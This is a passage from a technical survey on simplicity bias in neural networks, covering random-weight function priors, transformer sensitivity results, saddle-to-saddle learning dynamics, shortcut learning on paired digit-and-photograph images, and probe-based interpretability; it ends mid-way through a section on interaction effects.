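With 64 examples and δ = 0.05, the expected error is at most 21% if one random network in a thousand fits the examples. If all functions were equally likely, P(U) would be 2^−64 and the limit would be 56%, which is worse than guessing. Trained networks don't get their weights by random draws, so Valle-Pérez and colleagues add an informal assumption that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, samples almost uniformly from the weight settings that fit.

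### How the bias offsets the number of complex functions

Random weights can strongly favor individual simple functions and still usually produce complex ones, because there are far more complex functions. Roughly 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits, so there are about 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions as 20-bit functions. If P(f) falls as 2^−K, each 20-bit function is 2^80 times as likely as each 100-bit function, so random weights produce the two groups about equally often. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−K/2), each 20-bit function is still about a trillion times as likely as each 100-bit function, but the 100-bit functions as a group are about a trillion times as likely as the 20-bit group.

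In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether this difference in strength matters. Earlier experiments could hardly change the bias towards simple functions, so they could not rule out that some other property of the networks made them generalise. The new experiment used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. In tanh networks, larger random weights weaken the bias.

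The networks had seven inputs and ten layers of 40 neurons. The team drew 100 million weight settings at each of several weight scales, from 1 to 8. At scale 1, all levels of Lempel-Ziv complexity were about equally likely, so the bias toward simple functions almost exactly cancelled the increase in the number of functions as complexity grows. At scale 8, random weights were orders of magnitude more likely to give complex functions. The team estimates that the simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability, but this bias was too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. ReLU networks behaved at every scale nearly as these networks did at scale 1.

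The team then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. On simple targets, networks that started at scale 8 made significantly more errors than those that started at scale 1. The function that training produced most often was typically simpler than the target at scale 1 and more complex than the target at scale 8. With 100 training inputs, all 10,000 runs at scale 1 produced functions with a complexity of about 70 or less, while all 10,000 runs at scale 8 produced functions with a complexity of about 70 or more.

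The networks did badly on very complex targets at both scales. Every learner does equally badly on unseen inputs when its performance is averaged over all possible targets. The bias toward simple functions helps only because the targets people care about tend to be simple.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues could also predict where training would end up. Their estimate of the chance that a trained network computes a function of complexity K is proportional to

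P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m,

where P(K) is the probability that random weights give that complexity, ε(K) is the error rate of the best functions at that level, and m is the number of training examples. If the best functions at some level err on 10% of inputs, 64 examples reduce that level's weight by a factor of about 850. At scale 1, where P(K) is nearly flat, this is enough to concentrate the prediction around the target's complexity. At scale 8, P(K) favours complex functions so heavily that the examples cannot fully correct it. The formula contains nothing about gradient descent, yet it captured the main trends in the trained networks. For functions of seven bits, then, the map from weights to functions accounts for most of the difference between good and bad generalisation.

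### Part of the bias is towards unbalanced outputs

Some of the frequent functions are simple only because they give the same output for nearly every input. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that a single neuron with n binary inputs and no constant term is biased toward such functions. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the number of input combinations for which the neuron outputs 1 takes each value from 0 to 2^n − 1 with the same probability, 2^−n.

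The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. There are 2^n patterns of signs, all equally likely, and each gives a different value of t. In the table for two inputs, for example, one function has t = 0, two have t = 1, two have t = 2 and one has t = 3, and each of these four groups has a total probability of 1/4.

With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, compared with 2^−128 if all functions were equally likely. The neuron can compute seven functions with t = 1, which have an average probability of 1/896. There should be far more functions that output 1 for about half the inputs, but all the functions with a given t share a total probability of 1/128, so a typical one is much less likely.

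Additional layers strengthen this preference. For infinitely wide ReLU networks, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that each further layer lowers the average entropy of the outputs or leaves it unchanged, under mild conditions on the constant terms. In their samples of very deep networks, the probabilities of the two constant functions approached one half each. One known exception is a single neuron without a constant term whose inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. It always outputs 1 for exactly half of the possible inputs, because opposite inputs get opposite outputs.

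This result casts some doubt on the sampling experiments, because a network that always gives the same answer is useless as a classifier. Functions that output very few ones also have low Lempel-Ziv complexity, so a preference for unbalanced outputs could account for much of the pattern. To separate the two effects, the team compared only functions with the same t. Among the functions that a seven-input neuron can compute with t = 64, the seven most frequent were the ones that copy a single input, so a preference for simple functions remains when the balance is fixed. This preference was weaker when the weights came from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve, although the distribution of t was the same for both. When the training examples contain both labels in similar numbers, the remaining preference is the one that matters, because no constant function fits them.

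### The bias depends on the network's components

The contrast between tanh and ReLU suggests that not all neural networks are biased towards simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which components produce this bias. They gave random weights to networks with two continuous inputs and plotted each network's output over a grid of points as a greyscale picture. They measured the picture's complexity by the average frequency of the waves that add up to it, by the average order of the polynomials that add up to it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

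Almost all random ReLU networks had low complexity, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions became much more complex as the weights grew or layers were added. This is because doubling the input of a ReLU only doubles its output, so larger weights stretch the function without adding new bends. Larger inputs push tanh towards its flat ends and turn a gentle slope into nearly a step, and several layers of steps produce many abrupt changes.

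Other components also made a difference:

- Layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a standard mean and spread, made complexity independent of the size of the weights.
- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth, even with tanh.
- Multiplying internal values with each other, as attention layers do, raised complexity even in ReLU networks.
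- The number of neurons per layer had no effect, although it determines which functions a network can express.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but the team found it practically useless because, without a bias, it does not generalise to new inputs. This supports the view that generalisation needs some bias. The result also means that part of the evidence for a general preference for simplicity is a selection effect, since researchers kept the components that worked on their tasks, and these happen to favour simple functions.

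The preference for simple functions can be a handicap on some tasks. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues report that architectures biased towards more complex functions can learn targets such as modular arithmetic better and rely less on shortcuts. In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an algorithm to learn the activation function for each task. On several tasks, the learned functions favoured higher complexity and outperformed ReLU. On image classification, the best ones were nearly identical to ReLU and its close relative GELU. The claim that most weight settings give simple functions is well supported for common architectures, but how much this helps depends on the task.

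### Why sensitive functions are fragile in transformers

Most language models are transformers, which combine several of these components. Attention gives each position of the input a weighted average of values from the other positions. Residual connections and layer normalisation surround the attention layers. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues found that transformers with random weights also produce sequences of low complexity. The most precise results for transformers, however, use sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips in the input that change the output.

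Flipping one bit changes an average over n positions by only about 1/n. Without layer normalisation, the same is true of the whole transformer, so on a long input no single bit can have much influence on the output at another position. Layer normalisation can amplify a small difference because it divides by the spread of a layer's values, which may be close to zero. Earlier work had shown that this amplification lets a transformer compute parity in principle, though training did not find the solution.

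In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove a lower limit on the weights and amplification needed to use the loophole. The average squared amplification, multiplied by a constant that depends on the size of the weights, must be at least about s/√(n·log n), where s is the function's average sensitivity and n is the input length in bits. For parity, s equals n, so the limit is about 5 for 100 bits and about 33 for 10,000 bits, and the weights or the amplification must keep growing with the length. For a function that copies the first bit, s is 1 and the limit approaches zero as the input gets longer.

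Strong amplification also magnifies small changes in the weights. Hahn and Rofin measure this by shifting all the weights by a total distance ρ in a random direction. The sharpness of the transformer at that point is the average squared change in its output, over random inputs and directions. Suppose the outputs are −1 and 1, and the width of the layers is more than 12 times their number. Then, for an arbitrarily small shift and long enough inputs,

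sharpness ≥ s/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the width).

For parity, s/n is 1. A transformer that always output 0 would also show an average squared change of 1, so on long enough inputs even a tiny shift can do as much damage as always outputting 0. At any fixed input length, a small enough shift may do no harm, but for any fixed shift there are inputs long enough for it to matter.

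The weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated points, and nearby settings compute different, usually much less sensitive functions. Random weights will almost never compute parity, and training has to descend very steep slopes to reach weights that do. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the slopes around trained solutions became steeper with input length for parity, but not for majority, the function that outputs 1 when more than half the bits are 1. The theorem predicts no steepening for majority, because its average sensitivity is about √n and s/n therefore shrinks towards zero.

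The transformer's difficulty in learning parity comes from its architecture and the way it produces its answer. The difficulty disappears if the transformer can generate intermediate results. Recurrent networks, which read the input one bit at a time and update an internal state, learn parity easily and compute it correctly on inputs longer than those in training.

### Functions that random transformers cannot compute on long inputs

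Average sensitivity can hide large differences between inputs. The majority function, for example, is very sensitive on nearly balanced inputs and not sensitive at all on most others. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (June 2026) study sensitivity input by input in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They prove that, once the inputs are long enough, almost every transformer has some inputs for which no single-bit flip changes the output.

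The theorem assumes that the number of layers L and the width D stay fixed while the input length N grows. The weights are drawn at random, either uniformly from a bounded region or from certain bell curves, and the numbers that encode positions are fixed in advance. The transformer's output must also be above zero by at least a fixed margin for one answer, and below zero by at least that margin for the other, at every input length. Without this condition, a transformer could count as correct even if its outputs for the two answers moved ever closer together as N grew.

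Practical implementations add a small constant ε to the quantity that layer normalisation divides by. This limits amplification, and Kövér and colleagues show that transformers can then compute only constant functions on sufficiently long inputs. This may not matter at realistic lengths, because the limit is very high. With the common value ε = 0.00001 and six layers, their formula gives a maximum amplification factor of about 10^15.

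The main theorem deals with ε = 0, where there is no ceiling. The proof identifies the dangerous weight settings, those for which some layer's values have a spread close to zero on a given input. These settings occupy only a small volume. For the rest, amplification grows too slowly to make up for the 1/N influence of a single bit, so a flip cannot move the output across the margin. Adding up the dangerous volumes over many inputs and all lengths shows that, with probability 1, a random transformer has at least

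N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity zero for every sufficiently large N.

The guarantee holds only when the input length N is "sufficiently large". For a transformer of width 512 with six layers, the formula gives about N^37.6 such inputs, but there are only 2^N inputs in total, and 2^N is smaller than N^37.6 until N reaches 312. The guarantee therefore cannot begin before that length, and it may begin much later.

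On long enough inputs, almost no weight settings compute a function that has too few inputs of sensitivity zero. Parity is one such function, because flipping any bit changes its output. Another is the function that copies the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. Majority is not ruled out, because it has exponentially many inputs of sensitivity zero. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weight settings that compute majority fill a region of positive volume, but they have not proved it.

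They also checked whether the result reflects a real bias or whether inputs with sensitivity zero are common in all functions. If coin tosses determine a function's outputs, a given input has sensitivity zero with probability 2^−N, because all N neighbours must share its output. There are 2^N inputs, so the expected number with sensitivity zero is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. For random transformers the chance is 100%. The number of such inputs differs even more. A coin-toss function has about one, while the theorem guarantees that a transformer has a number that grows as a power of N.

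In the experiments, the bias appeared at shorter lengths than the theorem covers. The team used inputs of 100 bits and four ways of drawing the weights, with 500 random transformers for each. The vast majority of inputs had zero or near-zero sensitivity. The team then trained transformers on several functions. All the models trained on majority or on copying the first bit learned their task perfectly, while those trained on parity failed. The models that learned to copy the first bit do not contradict the theorem, which only requires errors at some greater length, but they show that the theorem does little to limit what transformers can do on inputs of ordinary size.

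The theorem also does not strictly apply to trained weights, because they are not drawn at random. Kövér and colleagues point out that if training worked like Bayesian inference from random weights, it could never reach a function with zero starting probability. Training only resembles such inference, so this is a reason to expect the bias to persist but does not prove that it will.

None of these results shows that transformers are biased toward short programs, since both of the excluded functions have very short ones. Hahn and Rofin prove that parity even has a simple program that works at every input length in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Conversely, a function that outputs 1 only on a long list of scattered inputs has low sensitivity but needs a long description. A transformer strongly biased toward low sensitivity could therefore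 learn a function that has no short symbolic abstraction.

### How much of the starting bias survives training

The results so far concern networks with random weights, and training may move a network far from where it started. Some evidence suggests that the initial bias toward simple functions persists. The formula of Mingard, Rees and colleagues predicted the outcome of training from random weights alone, and Teney, Hartmann and colleagues found a strong correlation between a network's complexity before and after training. They also cite experiments in which optimisation without gradients found networks that generalised as often as those trained by gradient descent, which suggests that gradient descent is not the only source of the bias.

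*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, May 2026) raises a serious objection. The team trained image classifiers from 25 scales of random starting weights, with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten repetitions of each combination. The main experiment used only nine-layer ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections, trained on CIFAR-10 images. For each training procedure, the team measured the gap in test accuracy between the best and the worst starting scale. A large gap means that the trained network still depends on the scale of its starting weights.

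| Training procedure, batches of 128 | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.001, 300 passes through the data | 26.5 points |
| The same with 5,000 passes | about 26 points |
| Plain stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
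| Standard recipe with momentum, weight penalty and altered copies of the images | 0.0 points |

With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest starting scale to 58.6% at the largest, although all of these networks fitted at least 99.5% of their training examples. With the standard recipe, accuracy no longer depended on the starting scale and reached 94.2%, the highest in the study.

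Das and colleagues explain the difference with a model that has only two weights, a and b, and predicts a·b·x. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes, so the trained weights still depend on where they started. A penalty on large weights makes a² − b² decay exponentially. Random batches with finite steps also shrink it, but much more slowly. How much the starting point still matters therefore depends on accumulated quantities such as the penalty strength multiplied by the sum of all learning rates. When this product was 0.94, the spread was still 17.4 points, and when it was 4.7, the spread was below one point. Longer training did not help because the learning rate was tiny, so the sum stayed small even after five thousand passes.

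They conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from the training procedure, not from the map from weights to functions. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it measured accuracy and the size of the weights, not the complexity of the learned functions. The networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, so multiplying the preceding weights by a constant hardly changes the function. Networks at different starting scales should therefore have begun with much the same preference for simple functions. The scale mainly changed how training proceeded, because a step of a given size alters large weights proportionally less. Even if training removes the effect of the starting scale, the map can still influence the result, since the same architecture determines the function for every weight setting that training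 reaches.

The results undermine the assumption that stochastic gradient descent chooses almost uniformly among the weight settings that fit. If it did, networks that fitted the same examples could not differ by 26 points depending on their starting scale. The assumption may hold approximately for some training procedures, but it clearly fails for others. Das and colleagues tested only ResNets with batch normalisation on one set of small pictures, and they treat their time scales as organising principles, not as theorems about such networks. They consider training large language models one of the most pressing cases to study next, because other researchers have found that the random starting point can leave measurable traces there.

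## Why training learns simple features first, and when it stops there

The order in which gradient descent learns is another source of simplicity. A network's error often stays level for a long time, drops quickly, then levels off again. The network learns something new at each drop, so partway through training it computes a simpler function than it will at the end. If the first things it learns already predict the training labels, it may never learn the rest.

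### Learning one direction at a time

A small linear network shows the mechanism. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. The correct outputs are 3·x1 and x2. One hidden neuron connects x1 to the first output, another connects x2 to the second, and neither has an activation function. All four weights start at 0.001.

The two weights on a path start equal and stay equal, so we can call both of them w. The path multiplies its input by w², and the correct multiplier s is 3 for the first path and 1 for the second. With squared error and very small steps, gradient descent changes w at the rate

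dw/dt = w · (s − w²).

The term in brackets is the error that remains. The factor w appears because each weight affects the output only through the other. If all the weights were exactly zero, none of them would change, even though the error would be large. This is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the error still falls in some directions.

Near the saddle point w² is negligible, so w grows like e^(s·t). The first path's weights take about 2.3 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 1. In that time the second path's weights, whose s is a third as large, grow only to 0.01, a hundredth of the size of the first path's.

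| Time | First multiplier (target 3) | Second multiplier (target 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000007 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

From time 3 to time 5, the error barely changes. The network is close to a second saddle point, where the first path has finished learning and the second is still almost zero. It computes 3·x1 for the first output and roughly zero for the second. A network with a single hidden neuron could compute the same function.

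The same ordering can appear in ordinary networks, where every neuron has random connections to all inputs and outputs. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) analyses two-layer linear networks whose random starting weights have a small typical size ε. Here the strengths s1, s2 and so on are the singular values of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. Each one measures how strongly a direction in the inputs varies together with a direction in the outputs. When the weights along the strongest direction reach a size of about 1, the others are still only about ε^(1 − s2/s1). For ε = 0.001 and strengths of 3 and 1, this gives 0.01, as in the example.

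### Neurons, kernels and attention heads

Zhang and colleagues extend this account to convolutional and attention-based networks. They call a function simple if the architecture can express it with few units (hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads). Two of their results hold at any depth. First, if a narrow network has a point of zero slope, every wider network of the same type has matching points that compute the same function. Second, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a wide network can behave like a narrower one for a long stretch of training.

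What makes the network learn in stages depends on the architecture. In linear networks it is the difference in strength between directions in the data. In a simplified form of attention it is the difference in starting weights between heads, because a head's growth depends on the square of its size. For a single weight with dv/dt = v², the solution is

v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t).

If one head starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0008, the first reaches 1 at time 999, when the second has only reached 0.004. Which head reaches 1 first is therefore a matter of chance and has little to do with the data.

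These two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding neurons to a linear network hardly changed its learning curve, while adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because with more heads the largest starting values lie closer together. Making the directions in the data equally strong removed the intermediate plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in attention networks. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both. Networks with tanh activations probably don't learn this way in general, even though their weights also line up along one direction early in training.

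The analysis of learning over time covers only two-layer networks, and part of it is heuristic. For deeper networks there are simulations and partial theorems. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deep ReLU networks with small starting weights leave the first saddle point. In the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other in that layer, a factor of 2 at the sixteenth layer.

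Some of the same pattern appears in practical networks, even though their weights do not start near zero. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tracked the weight matrices of networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. The largest singular values grew disproportionately, and the effective number of directions in each matrix generally fell during training. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last kept performance close to the full network's. However, the weights of neighbouring layers did not line up as the theory of linear networks assumes, and Yunis concludes that existing theory does not capture the behaviour of these networks.

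A network that uses few units or few directions may still have no short description. A neuron that takes a 32-by-32-pixel colour image as input has 3,072 weights, and if these follow no pattern, a formula for even that one neuron is too complicated to read.

### What networks learn first

Evidence from trained networks also suggests that they learn simpler functions first. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) summarizes *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Kalimeris et al., 2019) as finding that networks first learn a linear model and retain it until training ends. Later training therefore seems to add to the linear model rather than replace it.

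Refinetti and colleagues (2023) described the order of learning in more detail, in terms of the statistics that distinguish the classes. According to the summary of this work in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), networks first learn differences between the class means, then differences in covariance, which describes how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later statistics that involve three or more inputs.

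Learning from the means of single inputs and learning from products of pairs are separate steps, as a case with two inputs of −1 or 1 shows. If x1 equals x2 in one class and −x2 in the other, each input can average zero in both classes, so the means carry no information about the class, but the product x1·x2 separates the classes perfectly. The parity of three or more random bits can't be predicted from any smaller group of those bits, so a network that learns from lower-order statistics first has no signal to learn from at the start.

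Belrose and colleagues extended the finding to real data in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). One of their tests uses artificial data that match the real classes in their means, or in their means and covariances, but not in higher-order statistics. As a network trains on real data, its error on the artificial data falls and then rises. This suggests that the network first learns to use the statistics the two data sets share, then begins to rely on statistics the artificial data lack.

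Language models show a similar progression. Michaelov and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's predictions first correlate with how common each word is, then with two-word and later three-word statistics. Chang and Bergen found part of the mechanism the same year. Early in training, language models develop a subnetwork that predicts the next word from the current word alone. Biderman and colleagues report that these patterns hold across model sizes and architectures.

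All of these results except Chang and Bergen's concern the function a network computes. Low-order statistics can also require a very long description. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a full table of two-word statistics has 2.5 billion entries.

### Simple or merely frequent

Biderman and colleagues point out that networks may instead first learn the patterns that occur most often in the training data. Nature, or the way people collect data, may make those patterns easy to describe with low-order statistics. The preference for simplicity would then come from the data rather than from training.

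The two-path network fits this explanation. Its paths are equally simple, since each multiplies one input by a constant. The network learns the first path sooner only because its signal is three times as strong, and swapping the strengths would reverse the order. In linear networks, the order of learning depends on the strength of each signal in the data, and the equations contain no measure of description length.

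Biderman and colleagues also mention a case that no theory has clearly predicted. OpenFold, a model of protein structure, appeared to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, so its early predictions were nearly the best possible flattened versions of its final three-dimensional ones. They ask whether anyone could have predicted this from existing work on simplicity bias. They also note that researchers haven't unified the finding that networks learn statistics of increasing order with the finding that they learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones.

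To separate the effects of simplicity and frequency, an experiment needs two features that predict the label equally often but differ in complexity. Researchers have built such datasets, but mainly to study what networks fail to learn.

### A digit beside a picture

Shah and colleagues constructed the best-known example in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Each image combines a handwritten digit from the MNIST data set with a small photograph from CIFAR. Images in the first class pair a 0 with a car, and images in the second pair a 1 with a truck. Either the digit or the photograph alone is enough to classify every image.

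To find out which half a network used, they randomised each half in turn and measured the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random image from one class above a random image from the other. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The AUC stayed at 1.00 when they randomised the photographs and fell to about 0.5 when they randomised the digits. All the convolutional networks they tested relied on the digit alone. Networks of several other types behaved the same way on synthetic data, and neither regularisation nor changing the optimiser altered the result.

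How often each half of the image predicts the label can't explain this, because the digit and the photograph both predict it in every image. How often particular pixel patterns repeat might explain it. Zeros look much alike, while cars differ in colour, angle and background, so any particular arrangement of pixels is far more common among the digits. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, because the simpler half of the image is also the more repetitive one.

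The networks never went on to learn the photographs because there was no error left to correct. In the two-path example, the second path eventually grew because the first could not remove the last 0.50 of error. In the paired images, the digit removes all the error. With the usual classification loss, each example affects the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. At the start p is about 0.5, and once the digit has raised it to 0.999, each example has only one five-hundredth of its initial effect. Features of the photograph that have not developed by then hardly develop afterward.

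Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in 2021. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes their theorem that a strong feature weakens a network's response to the others. It also describes a simpler setting that Shah and colleagues analysed. One input separates the classes at a single threshold, while another has one class in the middle and the other on both sides. Training pushes the weights for the first input steadily, but its pushes on the weights for the second fluctuate. In the same example, Chiang and colleagues found that the simple solution takes up about a million times more volume in weight space than the complex one. The preference for simple functions among random weights and the order of learning therefore both favour the simple input here, and we cannot tell from the outcome alone how much each contributes.

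Even after training has converged, a network may rely more on the features it learned first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyses linear networks and finds that shortcuts correspond to the components that training learns fastest, and that these still contribute more to the output than other features at convergence.

### Is the photograph represented inside the network?

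Yunis returned to the paired images to test whether the photographs leave any trace inside the network. He trained a four-layer network with 256 neurons per hidden layer, then replaced either the digit or the photograph in each test image with one from a different class, keeping the original label. Replacing the digits made the network misclassify nearly 100% of images, while replacing the photographs made no difference. The two strongest directions in the first layer detected the digit and gave little weight to the photograph.

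He then retrained the network from scratch up to 50 times. After each round, he took the three strongest directions in every weight matrix except the last and prevented all later rounds from using them. The networks from early rounds still relied on the digit. In later rounds, exchanging the photographs caused errors on more than 60% of images, while exchanging the digits caused far fewer errors than before. Validation error also rose, because cars and trucks are harder to tell apart than zeros and ones. The same architecture could therefore learn to use the photographs, but ordinary training had not required it to. Muon, a newer optimiser that gives more weight to weaker directions, did not help.

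A network might contain information that doesn't show up in its outputs. To look for it, Yunis combined the middle layers of five networks and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes internal activations as input, to tell cars from trucks. The probe was right 65.1% of the time for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late rounds, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is weak evidence that networks relying on the digit also represent the vehicle. Yunis warns that the percentages are probably too high, because the probe was nearly as large as the original network. The difference between early and late networks is about as large as the uncertainty in the late figure. Random weights can also pass on some information about an image, so a score above chance does not show that training created a vehicle feature.

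Even an accurate probe would not show that the network uses what the probe finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes by changing activations along the directions they find. Probes fitted without regularisation decoded their target, but changing activations along their directions did not have the effect expected of a feature the network uses. This happened in a small transformer even when the probe's training data covered every possible input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) adds that a probe can succeed on a rich mixture of random features in which most of the variation is unrelated to the probed variable. For the paired images, the exchange test is stronger evidence than a probe, and it indicates that information about the vehicle had almost no effect on the early networks' answers.

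### When the shortcut is imperfect

Shortcuts in real data usually have exceptions, and these can keep a network learning after it has found the shortcut. Suppose the digit matched the label in only 95% of the paired images. A network that relied on the digit alone would settle at a confidence of about 95%. Each of the few exceptions would then affect training much more than each of the many images that fit the digit. Together, all the images would push the network towards using the photograph about a fifth as strongly as at the start of training, whereas with a perfect shortcut this push shrinks towards zero. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for why networks sometimes learn more than the shortcut. It suggests that the exceptions dominate training once the examples that fit the shortcut have little effect, and that in capable models this can overcome the preference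 for simplicity.

Whether the shortcut wins early on depends on both its strength and its reliability. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a linear model with one input for the true feature, of strength β_c, and one for a shortcut of strength β_s that agrees with the label in a fraction α of examples. The shortcut dominates if

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c.

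The two sides are the average pulls on the two weights at the start of training. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time has 2α − 1 = 0.8, so it dominates if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the true feature. A shortcut that is right 60% of the time must be more than five times as strong.

Timing matters too. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) added textures to images and varied how well they predicted the label early in training. When a texture was highly predictive early on, models often failed on images where it conflicted with the object. Degrading the images did not prevent this if the texture still predicted the label. Making the texture less predictive at first reduced reliance on it, but later training on data rich in shortcuts could quickly undo the benefit. The amount of data also matters, as Marty and colleagues'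 experiment with coloured digits showed.

### Parities with noise and shortcuts

Paren's study controls reliability and difficulty separately. Each feature is a string of d bits, half of which are relevant. The label is the parity of the relevant bits, flipped with a fixed probability. The network has to learn from examples which bits are relevant. For d = 16 there are 12,870 possible choices, so 14 bits are enough to specify the right one. For d = 22 there are 705,432, which makes the search much harder, but specifying the right one still takes only 20 bits.

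Paren trained multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers) and small transformers. With 8,000 examples and no noise, both reliably learned the parity for d = 16, although the examples covered at most an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. Memorising the examples would have fitted the training data equally well, so the preference for structured functions helped.

More data improved the perceptrons, which learned parities up to d = 22 with 80,000 examples. Transformers trained for a fixed 10,000 steps got worse beyond 8,000 examples, because more varied data slowed their training. The table shows the transformers' accuracy on new inputs for d = 18, both with 10,000 steps and with a number of steps that grows in proportion to the data.

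| Training examples | Fixed budget | Growing budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.1% | 100% |

At 8,000 examples the two budgets are identical, so the five-point difference in that row roughly shows how much results vary between runs. With 80,000 examples and the fixed budget, the transformer scored only 50.6% even on its training data, so it had learned almost nothing, not even a simpler rule.

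With noisy labels, transformers were less sensitive to noise than perceptrons, but more sensitive to feature length. Perceptrons often memorised the wrong labels. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation. All the networks used variants of the Adam optimiser.

In the experiment closest to the paired images, five short features each agreed with the label 60% of the time, and one longer feature always agreed with it. If the short features err independently, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time, which leaves a large error that the long feature could remove. Yet with 8,000 examples, both perceptrons and transformers struggled to use the long feature once it had ten or more bits. When the short features had only two bits each, this threshold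 rose to 14 bits. Both networks fitted about 99.9% of the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the labels that the short features got wrong. When every batch contained new examples, so memorising was impossible, the perceptrons improved, but the transformers often did worse.

Unlike the digit in the paired images, these shortcuts left a lot of error to correct. The networks still failed to learn a parity rule that makes no errors and takes only a few bits to specify, because parities are hard for gradient descent to find.

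### A faithful description of the wrong concept

Suppose a researcher extracts a rule from an ordinary network trained on the paired images. "The digit is 0" and "the photograph shows a car" both predict the network's choice of the first class on nearly every ordinary test image, because the two features always occur together. A researcher who expected a vehicle classifier could therefore report the car rule with measured fidelity close to 100%. If the researcher then swaps the digits between the two classes, the digit rule still matches the network on almost every image, but the car rule matches it on almost none.

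The digit rule is therefore short, readable and faithful to the network, but it is the wrong concept if the purpose was to recognise vehicles. A higher fidelity score would not reveal the problem. To find it, Yunis needed images in which the digit and the photograph disagree, and he could make those only because he already knew which two features to separate.

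## Sparse interactions between inputs as a test of the claim

A more systematic test than exchanging two known features is to divide an input into parts and hide them in every possible combination. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has built a research programme on this idea, argues that a trained network's output for a given input is the sum of a few joint effects, or interactions, each tied to a particular set of parts. In this section, a concept is one of these interactions, and the symbolic abstraction is a weighted list of them.

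### Hiding every combination of parts

The method starts with one input, such as a sentence, and n of its parts, such as ten words. The researcher hides the words in every possible combination, replacing each hidden word with a neutral stand-in, and records the network's output each time. Ten words give 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the sentence. The recorded output is a single number, usually the log odds of the correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that answer. The log odds are 0 when p is 50% and about 2.2 when it is 90%.

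Let v(T) be the output when only the parts in the set T are visible. The interaction effect of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ over all sets T within S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

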